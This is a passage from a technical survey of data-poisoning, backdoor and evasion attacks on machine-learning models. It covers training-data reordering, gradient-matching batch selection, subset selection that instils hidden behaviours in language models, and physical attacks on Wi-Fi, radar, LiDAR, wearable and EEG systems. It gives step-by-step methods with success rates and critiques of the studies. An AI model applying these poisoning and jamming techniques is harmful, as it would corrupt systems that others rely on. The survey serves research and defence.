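As in online learning, each training step starts from the result of the last, so the order of the data matters. Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Batch A moves the weight halfway towards 1, and batch B moves it halfway towards −1. Training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and then −0.25. Training on B and then A takes it to −0.5 and then 0.25. The final weights have opposite signs because the later batch has more influence.

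Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, describe three ways to exploit this:

- **Reordering** changes the order of the batches but not their contents.
- **Reshuffling** moves examples between batches, still using each example once per epoch.
- **Replacing** swaps examples for others from the same dataset, so some appear repeatedly and others not at all.

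For the first two, the attacker lets one epoch pass normally while recording the data and training a surrogate on it. From then on, the attacker ranks the batches or examples by the surrogate's loss and supplies them in a harmful order, such as from lowest loss to highest. The table gives the best test accuracy each model reached, with 32 examples per batch and four different orders.

| Dataset | No attack | Reordered batches | Reshuffled examples |
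|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 78% to 80% | 26% to 31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76% | 51% to 54% | 18% to 31% |
| News articles | 91% | 90% to 92% | 57% to 89% |

Reshuffling does more damage because a batch of only easy or only hard examples has a gradient far from the average. The models attacked this way did best in the first epoch, before the attack began, and the image models then fell to roughly the accuracy of guessing.

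Order probably explains less of the accuracy loss in the table than it appears to, because the attacker reused the batches recorded in the first epoch, including the random crops and rotations that training normally varies each time. When the attacker instead collected new batches every epoch, reordering lowered accuracy on the image datasets by at most 3.2 percentage points. Reshuffling still reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 35% or less.

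A short attack can have lasting effects. Reordering the batches in the tenth epoch alone left a CIFAR-10 model about 3 percentage points less accurate at epoch 100.

### Imitating a triggered batch with ordinary images

Replacing examples can also plant a backdoor. Training uses only a batch's average gradient, so two batches with the same average gradient change the model in the same way, even if their images have nothing in common. An attacker can therefore look for ordinary images that have a similar effect on the model to poisoned ones.

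For example, suppose a model has two weights and a batch of triggered images would produce the gradient (2, −1). One ordinary image has the gradient (3, 1) and another has (1, −3). Neither is a good match, but their average is (2, −1), so training on the two together has the same effect as training on the triggered batch.

Shumailov and colleagues' attack works as follows:

1. Add the trigger to some training images and give them the target label. The victim's model never trains on these.
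2. Calculate the gradient that this triggered batch would produce.
3. Draw 300 random sets of ordinary images with their correct labels, and calculate the gradient of each set.
4. Pick the set whose gradient has the smallest Euclidean distance from the triggered one.
5. Supply it to the victim's model as the next batch, filling up to 30% of the batch with other ordinary images so that normal learning continues.

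An exact match is not always possible. If the second number in every ordinary gradient were twice the first, no combination could produce (1, 1). A real network has millions of weights, so the best of 300 random sets is only a rough match. The errors matter less over several batches, and most models learned the backdoor after three to five chosen batches.

The attack was tested on CIFAR-10 with two large triggers. One is a flag-like pattern across the whole image, and the other is nine white lines at the top. The table gives the share of triggered test images that received the target label. About 10% would do so by chance, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class.

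| Training data | Attacker | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, random order | None | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Triggered images, changed labels | Ordinary poisoning | 99.7% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Chosen images, flag trigger | White-box | 91.0% | 77.1% | 69.5% |
| Chosen images, flag trigger | Black-box | 56.3% | 48.8% | 68.1% |
| Chosen images, line trigger | White-box | 33.9% | 25.0% | 21.8% |
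| Chosen images, line trigger | Black-box | 17.6% | 16.6% | 16.2% |

The white-box attacker calculates gradients on the victim's model, and the black-box attacker calculates them on a surrogate. Shumailov and colleagues' summary gives 91% for the white-box attack with batches of 32 and 68% for the black-box attack with batches of 128. At equal batch sizes, the gap is 35 points for batches of 32, 28 for 64 and only 1 for 128. The results varied widely with the choice of target class, with standard deviations of 13 to 23 points for the flag, so the small gap at 128 may be due to chance.

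Clean accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained normally. The line trigger was much weaker, and its success rate in the black-box setting was only 6 to 7 points above the rate without an attack. Shumailov and colleagues found that their method mainly controls which wrong label a model gives to inputs unlike its training data. That may favour the flag trigger, which changes the whole image.

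The attacker needs a lot of control over the training process. The attack code could run in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the software that draws random samples, or the component that loads data in advance. The black-box attacker needs no prior knowledge of the model or the data, but the code must read every batch, train a surrogate and control what the victim's model receives.

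An attacker with that much access could probably add triggers to the images as they load. If the attacker instead chooses among ordinary images, every image and label passes inspection, both in storage and during training. A defender who records which examples the model trained on could still detect replacements, because some examples would appear too often, but would need to check the order as well to detect reshuffling.

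### Objects that already appear in photographs

An attacker can avoid editing images by using an everyday object as the trigger. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large photograph collection, for objects that often appear alongside others. Their method works as follows:

1. Link every pair of objects that appear together, and count the images they share.
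2. Choose a trigger object that has links to many others, such as jeans.
3. From the objects linked to the trigger, choose a group that rarely appear with each other. For jeans, these included guitars, motorcycles, umbrellas and skateboards.
4. Take the images that show both the trigger and one of these objects, and change their labels to the target label.

With a poisoning rate of 20%, models trained on Open Images gave the target label to 68% of test images that contained the trigger object. Clean accuracy was 72%, compared with 79% without a backdoor. Skipping the third step lowered clean accuracy to 58% and the attack's success rate to 63%, probably because the models also linked other objects to the target label.

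The photographs are unaltered but their labels are wrong, so this is still dirty-label poisoning. Wenger and colleagues consider it impractical to check every label in a large dataset by hand, but at this poisoning rate, checking a small sample would raise suspicion. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 20 images has a 99% chance of including at least one mislabeled image.

An attacker who chooses which images enter a dataset might also be able to avoid wrong labels by keeping photographs that show the trigger object with the target class and leaving out those that show it with other classes. Models can learn accidental links like this, such as between an object and its usual background, but Wenger and colleagues' experiments relied on relabelling.

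Some models have usable triggers that nobody planted. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 such triggers in 56 models downloaded from the internet. An attacker who finds one doesn't need access to the training data, but still has to add the trigger to inputs.

### Choosing a subset of the training data

*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can instil a behaviour in a language model just by choosing which existing examples to train it on. The paper uses preference data, in which each example contains a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. Training on such data makes the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely.

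Their method, logit-linear selection, starts with an instruction s that describes the desired behaviour, such as always answering in Spanish. A language model, the selector, then gives each example a score:

score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

P is the probability that the selector gives to a response, with or without the instruction. If the difference between the two log probabilities is 5 with the instruction and 2 without it, the score is 3. A high score means the instruction makes the selector favour the preferred response more strongly.

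*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments in which researchers kept the highest-scoring tenth of a standard preference dataset. They removed examples directly related to the behaviour, then trained a model on the remaining examples without the instruction.

Each example has only a slight connection to the behaviour, but the effects add up. Suppose every example moves the model by 0.01, towards the behaviour or away from it. In a random set of 1,000 examples, most of these effects cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.3 in either direction. If all 1,000 move the model towards the behaviour, the total is 10.

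Aden-Ali and colleagues got models to answer in Spanish by training them on selected examples that contained no Spanish. In another test, they removed every example that mentioned a chosen animal, but the trained model still mentioned it in unrelated answers. One response about personal budgeting compared unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. The effects also appeared when the model that selected the data and the model trained on it came from different families.

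*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on the selected data made the chosen trait stronger than in either the original model or a model trained on a random subset. The effect therefore depends on which examples the attacker chooses.

These experiments used language models rather than classifiers. The behaviour appears without a trigger, so ordinary testing could reveal it if the tester knew what to look for. The attacker must also be able to discard most of a dataset, as someone who filters training data for quality could.

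Syla and Li (2026) explain in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that reading the examples one at a time may not reveal the behaviour, because it comes from a statistical pattern across the whole set. A defender can look for that pattern instead. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* introduces SALVE, a method that searches for a text prompt capturing what a model learns from a dataset. One of the prompts it recovered from data selected to make a model malicious included the line "Your sole purpose is to deliver maximum suffering to others."

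## What an attacker can reach in sensor and signal systems

Changing the order of training data requires control of the computer that trains the model. Most people who could attack a sensor system have much less access, such as a radio transmitter in the next room, an app on someone's watch, or permission to add recordings to a shared dataset. Where they can reach the signal determines which parts of it they can select and how precisely they can change them.

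### From a movement to a label

Suppose an online service recognises activities from smartwatch data. When the wearer's arm moves, a sensor in the watch converts the acceleration into measurements. Software on the watch filters them, cuts them into windows and sends them to the service over a network. The service's classifier, trained on earlier recordings, then labels each window with an activity.

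An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) name three entry points for a home radar system: when the radar frames are created, when they are sent to a server in the house, and just before they are classified. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) also include the training data and the software that cleans the signal.

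| Entry point | What the attacker can select | What limits the change | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical quantity | Moment, place, sometimes the person | Transmit power or object size, timing, distortion on the way | Presence near the sensor |
| Sensor | Moment, sometimes the channel | Sensor noise and range, no knowledge of future readings | Tampered hardware |
| Device software | Moment, channel, single measurements, whole recordings | Valid range of values, computing time, delay | Malware or a malicious app |
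| Network link | Packets or whole recordings | Encryption, delay | A position on the network |
| Classification service | Which recording to submit, and as which user | Query limits, the service's records | An account |
| Training data | User, recording, label | Share of the dataset, checks on labels | Permission to contribute data |

An attacker near the sensor needs no password but has only coarse control. Shaking a watch disturbs all three axes of its accelerometer, while malware can change a single measurement on one axis. The physical attacker must also act before the next measurement exists, as in an attack on a live stream. Malware that holds back a complete window of measurements can use the last one to decide how to change the first.

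Someone who contributes training data has more time and can choose which people's recordings to alter. Researchers have poisoned brain, speech and radio data this way. The attacker may not need to alter the signal. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on radar activity recognition that change only the training labels. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) simulates an attacker who distorts radio signals before anyone records them, by pushing a transmitter's amplifier into the range where it no longer reproduces its input faithfully.

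### Attacks carried out physically

Wi-Fi can detect movement because people reflect and absorb radio waves. A receiver measures how the room changes the strength and phase of each packet at many frequencies (channel state information). A classifier can infer from a series of these measurements whether someone is walking, sitting down or falling.

Liu, He and colleagues, in *Time to Think the Security of WiFi-based Behavior Recognition Systems*, attacked four such systems by blocking some of their measurements. Wi-Fi devices listen before they transmit, and wait if another device is using the same channel. An attacker who transmits at the right moment therefore keeps the sensing system's transmitter from sending for as long as the interference lasts. At 100 packets a second, a two-second movement should produce 200 sets of measurements, and a tenth of a second of jamming blocks about ten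 of them.

The attack works as follows:

1. Find the sensing channel. Its packets arrive at regular intervals, unlike those of ordinary Wi-Fi traffic.
2. Write a jamming pattern as a string of bits that specifies when to transmit.
3. Improve the pattern with a genetic algorithm, which copies, combines and randomly alters the most successful strings. This avoids the need for a gradient, which deleted packets don't provide.
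4. Test each pattern on several recordings of the same movement and with different delays, because the attacker can't start at exactly the right instant.
5. Transmit the pattern when the person starts to move.

Normal recordings also have gaps, so the attacker keeps the number and length of the gaps within the usual range. In tests with 17 volunteers, the attack caused a wrong label over 80% of the time and could produce the attacker's chosen label 60% of the time. An attacker who only wants a wrong label needs no knowledge of the classifier. Forcing a chosen label requires knowing the classifier's design, though not its weights, and works best if the attacker can recreate the room. Liu and colleagues estimate a maximum range of about 43 metres with a $20 network card.

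Other attacks add signals instead of removing them. *WiAdv* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) fooled a Wi-Fi gesture recogniser more than 70% of the time on average. *IS WARS* uses interference from other wireless protocols, such as ZigBee, which many smart-home devices use. Han and colleagues also describe a device made from off-the-shelf parts that sends a radar false signs of walking or breathing without having to synchronise with it.

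A physical object can also serve as a trigger. *Physical Backdoor Attacks against mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bi, Singha and colleagues, 2025) uses a small metal reflector that a person can hide under clothing. The attacker adds poisoned recordings to the training data and later wears the reflector in front of the radar. Each gesture fills 32 radar frames, and the best position for the reflector varies between frames because the hand is moving. The attacker can't move the reflector for each frame, so they choose one position, giving more weight to the frames that most affect the classifier.

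In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues compared how a backdoor performed on stored data and on the road. The target was a system that detects vehicles in the cloud of points that LiDAR produces by timing reflected laser pulses. The attacker contributes training scans in which a car with an object on its roof lacks the box that should mark it as a car. The trained detector then tends to overlook cars with that object on the roof.

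The attacker uses a surrogate model to choose the position on the roof where the object most changes the network's description of the car. In stored scans, with 14% of the training examples poisoned, a ball of radius 0.4 metres hid 92% of cars when placed at the chosen position and 74% when placed at random positions. On the road, an exercise ball of the same size hid the car in 97% of scans, and a cargo bag hid it in 96%.

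The road results don't mean that the attack works better in the real world, because the two sets of tests used different scenes. The main road tests used a single parked car, which the LiDAR vehicle approached repeatedly, so many scans were nearly the same, while the stored scans covered all the vehicles in 100 different street scenes. Both success rates also include any cars that an unpoisoned detector would have missed.

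The road tests show how much precision the attack needs. The success rate was 92% when Zhang and colleagues moved the bag 10 centimetres to either side, and it fell to 76% when they replaced the bag with a cardboard box.

These attackers don't control individual measurements, but they can make large changes that look ordinary, such as gaps in a Wi-Fi recording or luggage on a car. The perturbation budget ε poorly predicts how suspicious such changes would seem.

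### Attacks simulated on stored data

According to Han and colleagues, most research on attacking wireless activity recognition alters the data directly. Some of these studies try to imitate the limits of a live attack. For example, Ozbulak and colleagues used stored radar recordings to attack hand-gesture classifiers. They gave the attacker one second to calculate each perturbation, kept every value within the range found in real recordings, and rounded each value to a level the file format could store.

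An attacker with full knowledge of the model succeeded every time using a multi-step variant of FGSM. When the surrogate and the target had the same design but were trained on data from different people, the success rate was 79% for a small network and 35% for a larger one. When their designs also differed, the rate was 19% to 30%. Ozbulak and colleagues attribute the low rates mainly to the time limit, which restricts attacks on larger networks more because each step takes longer.

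An attacker can also get around the time limit by preparing altered filler frames in advance. The classifiers take 50 frames, so the software fills out shorter gestures with copies of a standard frame, which the attacker can replace without changing the gesture. This worked 74% to 84% of the time on a known model, and 25% to 41% of the time when the attacker had neither the target's design nor its training data. However, the filler frames never pass through the radar, so only an attacker with access to the software can change them.

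Gopalakrishnan and Hailes measured how much physical limits weaken an attack on stored Wi-Fi recordings. They smoothed each perturbation over time, because a room's effect on radio waves changes only as fast as the people in it move. They also spread it across neighbouring frequencies, matched it to the usual relationship between the receiver's antennas, and capped its total energy. The table gives the attack's average success rates against activity recognition across five types of network.

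| Attack | Dataset | Without physical limits | With physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% |
| White-box | CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% |
| Transfer from another model | NTU-Fi | 8.8% | 3.5% |
| Transfer from another model | CSI-Bench | 14.4% | 5.0% |
| One perturbation for every recording | NTU-Fi | 59.1% | 30.3% |
| One perturbation for every recording | CSI-Bench | 72.3% | 20.5% |

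The limits reduce the success rate by half to three-quarters. Results vary widely between networks and perturbation sizes, with standard deviations often as large as the averages. The last two rows matter most for live attacks, because an attacker who reuses one perturbation doesn't need to know the recording in advance.

Gopalakrishnan and Hailes describe attacks on the stored data as an upper bound on the disruption an attacker could cause. The bound can apply only to added signals within their energy budget. It doesn't cover jamming that deletes whole packets, which produced the attacker's chosen label up to 60% of the time in a real room.

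### A separate perturbation for every window

The November 2025 study by Chathoth and Lee simulates an attack on recordings from wearable sensors on their way to a cloud service. It uses three datasets, all with accelerometer and gyroscope data:

- **Gait** has 74,142 inputs from 118 people. Each input is a pair of walking recordings, and the classifier decides whether both come from the same person.
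- **MotionSense** has recordings of six activities by 24 people carrying an iPhone.
- **UCI** is the smartphone dataset that Sah and Ghasemzadeh used, here with nine channels instead of three.

The attacker trains a generator G, a network that compresses a window x into a short description and expands this into a list of changes δ. The altered window is x′ = x + δ. If C is the classifier and t is the label the attacker wants, training minimises:

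loss = cross-entropy(t, C(x′)) + λ‖δ‖²

The first term falls as the classifier's output moves towards the attacker's label, and the second keeps the changes small. The constant λ balances the two. After training, the generator produces a new δ for each window without further optimisation.

Chathoth and Lee compared the generator with three simpler methods. Random perturbation adds a random number between −1 and 1 to each measurement. Fixed perturbation adds a constant to positive measurements and subtracts it from negative ones. Zero masking sets some measurements to zero. In this comparison, it zeroed every third channel for five consecutive measurements in every 50, or roughly 3% of the numbers. The table gives each method's success rate, then the mean absolute change.

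| Method | Gait | MotionSense | UCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, up to 1 | 0.07 (0.50) | 0.20 (0.50) | 0.67 (0.50) |
| Fixed, 1 | 0.39 (1.00) | 0.72 (1.00) | 0.67 (1.00) |
| Fixed, 5 | 0.84 (5.00) | 0.81 (5.00) | 0.72 (5.00) |
| Zero masking | 0.14 (1.92) | 0.03 (0.61) | 0.02 (0.28) |
| Generator | 0.91 (0.22) | 0.98 (0.08) | 0.97 (0.09) |

The generator succeeds more often than the simpler methods and makes smaller changes. But none of those methods uses information about the classifier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the generator beats an ordinary attack such as PGD. The smallest changes also come from one target label. For the other five labels, the mean change was 0.18 to 0.20 on MotionSense and 0.11 to 0.13 on UCI, with similar success rates.

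The results for zero masking are weak evidence about deleting measurements in general, because the masked positions follow a fixed pattern. Liu's jammer also removes measurements, but it searches for the moments that matter. The reported size of the masking changes is also doubtful, because setting a measurement to zero changes it by exactly 100%, yet the paper reports an average change of 123% for the gait data.

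In these tests, the generator learned from 70% of the classifier's own training data. When Chathoth and Lee trained it on separate recordings, it still succeeded at least 95% of the time on MotionSense and UCI, but it made much larger changes. On UCI, the mean change rose from 0.09 to between 0.56 and 0.74, which was larger than the random perturbation's. On gait, the success rate fell to between 54% and 81%.

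Attack success on gait rose with the amount of data the attacker had, but giving the attacker more data left less to train the classifier. When the attacker had 70% of the dataset, 20% went to testing and only 10% to training. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the classifier being weaker.

### Is it a black-box backdoor?

Chathoth and Lee's method is an evasion attack, because the classifiers were trained only on clean data and never changed. Chathoth and Lee call it a black-box backdoor attack, but it is neither black-box nor a backdoor.

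Two defences against backdoors, activation clustering and pruning, failed to stop the attack, but there was no planted backdoor for them to find. Activation clustering looks for poisoned examples that form a separate group inside the network, and pruning removes parts of the network that ordinary inputs don't need. Retraining the classifier on altered windows, a defence against evasion, did counter the original generator, but a new generator trained against the retrained classifier still succeeded 87% of the time on gait.

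"Black-box" is harder to justify. The paper says that the attacker sees only the classifier's predicted label. However, the training algorithm updates the generator's weights θ with the gradient of the loss, and by the chain rule the first term of that gradient is:

gradient = (effect of the output on the loss) × (effect of x′ on the output) × (effect of θ on x′)

The middle factor is the classifier's gradient with respect to its input. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to calculate it exactly. A predicted label can't replace it, because a tiny change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the label's gradient is usually zero.

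An attacker who can't calculate gradients through the model could estimate them from the service's probabilities, as AutoZOOM does, or train the generator against a surrogate model. The published algorithm includes neither step. The success rates therefore most likely describe a white-box attack, in which the attacker can't change the model but can calculate gradients through it.

Training the attack through a cloud service would be conspicuous, even without the extra queries needed to estimate gradients. The UCI training set has 7,352 windows, and passing 70% of them through the classifier in each of 200 training rounds takes about a million queries. The attack also works on UCI with 2% of the data, but that would still take about 29,000 queries.

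The attacker must also be able to rewrite sensor data before it leaves the device, and an attacker who can do that may not need a generator. They could make the service output "sitting" by sending an old recording of someone sitting. The UCI classifier labels 94% of unaltered windows correctly, so this would work almost as often as the generator. The generator has a clearer advantage if the service checks for repeated recordings, or if the attacker has no recording of the person they want to impersonate.

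The generator alters every window it receives. An hour of UCI data contains about 1,400 windows if they don't overlap, and the generator would make the classifier give nearly all of them the same label. A person who seems to sit or climb stairs for an hour without a break may attract attention, even if each change is tiny. An attacker who needs only a few wrong labels could run the generator on every window but send altered versions of only those that need the smallest changes. The published averages don't show how much smaller those changes would be.

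### Why success may not carry over to a live sensor

The generator needs a complete window of measurements before it can change the first one. A file already contains the complete window. On a watch, the attacker's software would have to hold the data back for 2.56 seconds. That delay may go unnoticed in an activity log, but not in a system that responds immediately. An attacker who acts on the sensor itself can't wait, and would have to predict the rest of the movement.

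Live windows may also overlap. If each measurement belongs to two windows, the generator will produce two different changes for it, but an attacker who acts before the software cuts the signal into windows can make only one. This conflict doesn't appear in stored datasets, where each window is a separate item. The attacker also has to know where the windows start. Coda and colleagues built a perturbation for one alignment with a speech recording, and it lost more than half its success at other alignments.

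Some combinations of changes are physically impossible. Turning a watch changes its gyroscope readings and the direction of gravity in its accelerometer readings, but the generator can change one without the other. In the UCI data, three of the nine channels are computed by subtracting gravity from three others. An attacker at the sensor could not change the two sets independently, and would have to learn a perturbation that still works after the subtraction.

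An attacker's radio signal reflects off walls and people on its way to the receiver, so the perturbation that reaches the classifier differs from the one the attacker sent. *Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) describes this distortion as inevitable. Backdoor triggers have a similar weakness. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that attacks with a fixed trigger become much less effective when the trigger's position or appearance differs from that in the training images.

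Attackers can prepare for some of this variation by training on different delays and recordings, as Liu's jammer does. The hardest part of the gait attack to reproduce in practice may be altering both recordings, because a real service already holds the enrolled user's recording and an attacker can alter only the new one. A test that perturbs both therefore gives the attacker control they would not have against a real service.

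## Selective poisoning of sensor and signal recordings

A few studies have measured how much an attacker gains by choosing which sensor or signal recordings to poison. The most detailed one is about brain signals.

### Publishing poisoned brain recordings

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. A brain-computer interface classifies short EEG recordings so that a person can control a device, for example by imagining a movement of the left or right hand. Brain signals differ between people, so a new user normally has to record labelled examples first. Developers can shorten or skip this step by training the classifier on other people's recordings.

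Jiang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Active Poisoning*, consider an attacker who offers such recordings for download. The attacker takes some recordings from one class, adds a trigger and gives them the label of the other class. Whoever downloads the data then aligns it with the new user's recordings before training. For each person, the alignment calculates R, the average covariance matrix of the channels, and transforms every recording X:

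X′ = R^(−1/2) · X

The alignment reduces the differences between people in how strongly the channels vary and how they vary together. It happens after the poisoning, so the trigger has to survive the alignment.

The trigger is a narrow period pulse, which comes from *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks* (2020). It resembles common electrical interference, so an attacker could add it while the electrodes are recording. The pulse raises every channel by an amount a for a fraction d of each period T:

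pulse(t) = a if φ ≤ (t mod T) < φ + dT, and 0 otherwise

The phase φ sets when the pulse starts within each period. Jiang and colleagues used a period of one second and a fraction of 20%, which gives a 0.2-second pulse every second. They drew a random phase for each recording. If the pulse always began 0.3 seconds into a recording, the model might learn to respond only to a pulse at that point, and the attacker would later have to know exactly when each recording started. With a random phase, the attacker can switch the pulse on at any time.

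### Four rules for choosing recordings

The attacker first trains a network on the clean recordings. Two of the rules then compare recordings with each other using the inputs to the network's final layer.

The first rule picks the most isolated recordings. It scores each one by the distance to its nearest neighbour and poisons those with the highest scores:

d(X) = smallest ‖X − X′‖ over all other recordings X′

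This should spread the trigger across many kinds of signal, but it also tends to select outliers. The second rule avoids them by poisoning the recording nearest the centre of each k-means cluster, as DFCS later did with images.

The other two rules use the network's output. If p(y) is the probability that the network gives to label y, its uncertainty about a recording is the entropy:

u = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

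The third rule poisons the recordings with the lowest entropy, which are the ones the network is surest about. For example, probabilities of 90% and 10% give an entropy of 0.33, while 60% and 40% give 0.67. Jiang and colleagues reason that relabelling a low-entropy recording distorts the decision boundary most, and that a trigger strong enough to override a confident label should also override a doubtful one. They treat low entropy as equivalent to a high probability for the correct label, but this holds only if the network's confident labels are right, because a 90% probability for the wrong label also gives 0.33.

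The fourth rule picks the recordings that would change the model least if it trained on their clean versions. For a simple classifier, the change is roughly:

c = (f(x) − y) · x

Here f(x) is the probability of the attacker's label, x is the list of numbers reaching the final layer, and y is 0 because the attacker poisons only recordings from the other class. For the same x, the change is a twentieth as large when f(x) is 0.02 as when it is 0.40. This rule therefore also tends to select recordings that the network classifies confidently, which explains why it and the entropy rule gave similar results.

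Confidently classified recordings may resemble each other, so Jiang and colleagues also tested two combined rules. Each rule scales the isolation score and one of the confidence scores to the same range, then adds them.

### Results on four EEG datasets

Each of the four datasets covers 7 to 16 people. Two contain recordings of people imagining left- and right-hand movements, one contains responses to pictures flashed on a screen, and one responses to feedback about whether the interface had selected the right item. Jiang and colleagues trained on everyone except one person, tested on that person, and repeated this for each person. They counted an attack as a success only if the network had labelled the recording correctly without the trigger.

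The table gives success rates averaged over the four datasets, with 5% of the recordings poisoned (about 60 in each hand-movement dataset). The number after each arrow is the success rate after the new user labels a fifth of their own recordings and fine-tunes the whole network on them.

| Recordings poisoned | EEGNet | DeepCNN | ShallowCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.8% → 47.7% | 68.1% → 18.1% | 27.0% → 4.7% |
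| Most isolated | 87.4% → 59.2% | 82.8% → 33.7% | 50.6% → 15.3% |
| Nearest cluster centres | 89.0% → 61.1% | 86.4% → 34.0% | 57.9% → 24.2% |
| Lowest entropy | 91.2% → 63.1% | 86.6% → 37.8% | 46.1% → 26.9% |
| Least model change | 92.3% → 66.7% | 88.5% → 38.1% | 48.8% → 30.4% |
| Lowest entropy and isolated | 92.6% → 68.2% | 89.0% → 43.7% | 61.9% → 37.6% |
| Least model change and isolated | 92.7% → 68.7% | 88.9% → 43.7% | 62.3% → 37.2% |

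Before fine-tuning, the six rules beat random choice in 71 of 72 combinations of rule, dataset and network. The exception was the isolation rule with EEGNet on the flashed pictures. For DeepCNN, the weakest rule gained 14.7 points over random choice and the best rule only 6.2 more, so using any rule mattered more than which one the attacker used. The gains shrank as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 10%. *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (2023) describes a similar pattern in speaker-recognition systems, where the selection method mattered mainly at low poisoning rates.

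Poisoning hardly changed the networks' accuracy on clean recordings. But that accuracy averaged only about 67% on tasks where guessing gives 50%, so these interfaces made many mistakes even without an attacker.

A stronger trigger can achieve more than a good choice of recordings. Jiang and colleagues also tried an irregular pulse that is on about 80% of the time, compared with 20% for the narrow pulse. In nine of the 12 combinations of dataset and network, the irregular pulse on randomly chosen recordings beat the narrow pulse on recordings chosen by any of the selection rules. Selection is more valuable to an attacker who has to keep the trigger weak.

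### When the user retrains or changes the data

Fine-tuning weakened every version of the attack, but attacks using the combined rules kept more of their success than those using random choice. With EEGNet on one of the hand-movement datasets, the success rate after fine-tuning was 45.6% with random recordings and 82.3% with the best combined rule. Selection helped much less on the flashed pictures. With DeepCNN, both combined rules had lower success rates (10.5% and 12.1%) than random choice (15.3%). Jiang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning erases the trigger more easily where its amplitude is small, and the amplitude was smallest in this dataset.

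Data augmentation, which adds modified copies of the recordings to the training set, gave little protection. The copies had added noise, a changed amplitude, shifted frequencies or weakened channels. Combining low entropy with isolation raised the success rate, averaged over these four changes and the four datasets, from 84.0% to 92.8% for EEGNet, from 66.6% to 87.6% for DeepCNN and from 41.4% to 71.3% for ShallowCNN. The isolation rule alone was less dependable, and with EEGNet on the flashed pictures it did 8 to 11 points worse than random choice under all four changes.

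Choosing which recordings to poison didn't help when the model could not learn the trigger. In one test, the new user imagined different movements from the people in the published data, and the alignment multiplied the recordings in each class by a separate matrix, which probably distorted the pulse. The attack on EEGNet with 20% of the recordings poisoned succeeded 24.7% of the time with random choice and 25.9% on average with the six rules. On the hand-movement data, the attack succeeded at most 0.4% of the time under every rule against a traditional classifier that used spatial filtering and a support vector machine.

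It is also unclear how well the selection carries over to a different network. When the attacker and the user had different networks, the attack still worked far better than on a model trained without poisoned data. But Jiang and colleagues did not compare these results with random selection, and they used a poisoning rate of 10%, at which selection adds little. The experiments also assume that the attacker controls everyone's recordings. Several of the rules selected very different numbers of recordings from different people, which an attacker who contributes only their own recordings could not do.

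### Spoken commands

Li Xinyuan, Joshi and colleagues (2024), in *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems*, studied a clean-label attack on a model that turns a spoken command into an action, an object and a place, such as "activate", "lights" and "kitchen". The attacker wants the model to output "deactivate" when someone says an "activate" command and a short car horn sounds. The attack works as follows:

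1. Train a surrogate on clean data, using the same design as the victim's model.
2. Rank the "deactivate" recordings by the surrogate's loss on their correct label, and pick those with the highest loss.
3. Perturb each one with PGD until the surrogate labels it "activate".
4. Add the horn and leave the correct label, "deactivate", in place.

Recordings that are already hard for the surrogate to classify need less perturbation in step 3. The best candidates are the "deactivate" training commands, about 1% of the total, that the surrogate labelled as "activate" without any perturbation. The table gives the success rate for each choice when the attacker poisons different shares of the "deactivate" recordings.

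| Choice of recordings | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.0% | 97.0% | 94.3% | 100% |
| Hardest | 79.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Easiest | 35.1% | 15.5% | 93.2% | 99.2% |

Li Xinyuan and colleagues also report a 99.3% success rate with 1.5% of the recordings poisoned. Both the 10% and the 1.5% are shares of the recordings eligible for poisoning, not of all the training data as they write in their summary, so the attacker alters an even smaller part of the dataset.

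The 99.3% comes from one training run. Ten repeats of the attack with different random seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. The results don't show an advantage over random choice at 10%, where hard recordings averaged 93.5% over ten runs and random choice reached 97.0% in its single run. The 58.5-point gap at 5% is stronger evidence for choosing hard recordings, but the easiest recordings also did better than random ones there, which suggests that single runs are a rough guide.

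The attack's success also depended on the horn's position. With 20% of the eligible recordings poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time when the horn was always at the start and 6.0% when its position was random. Random timing did not weaken the EEG attack in this way, perhaps because the pulse repeats every second while the horn sounds only once.

### Attacks on models that are not classifiers

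Two other studies tested selective poisoning on models that output a signal instead of a label. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked models that forecast quantities such as electricity use and weather. The attacker wants the forecast for one variable to follow a chosen pattern, such as a hump, whenever the trigger appears in the recent data. Each training example is a window of 96 time steps followed by the values the model should predict.

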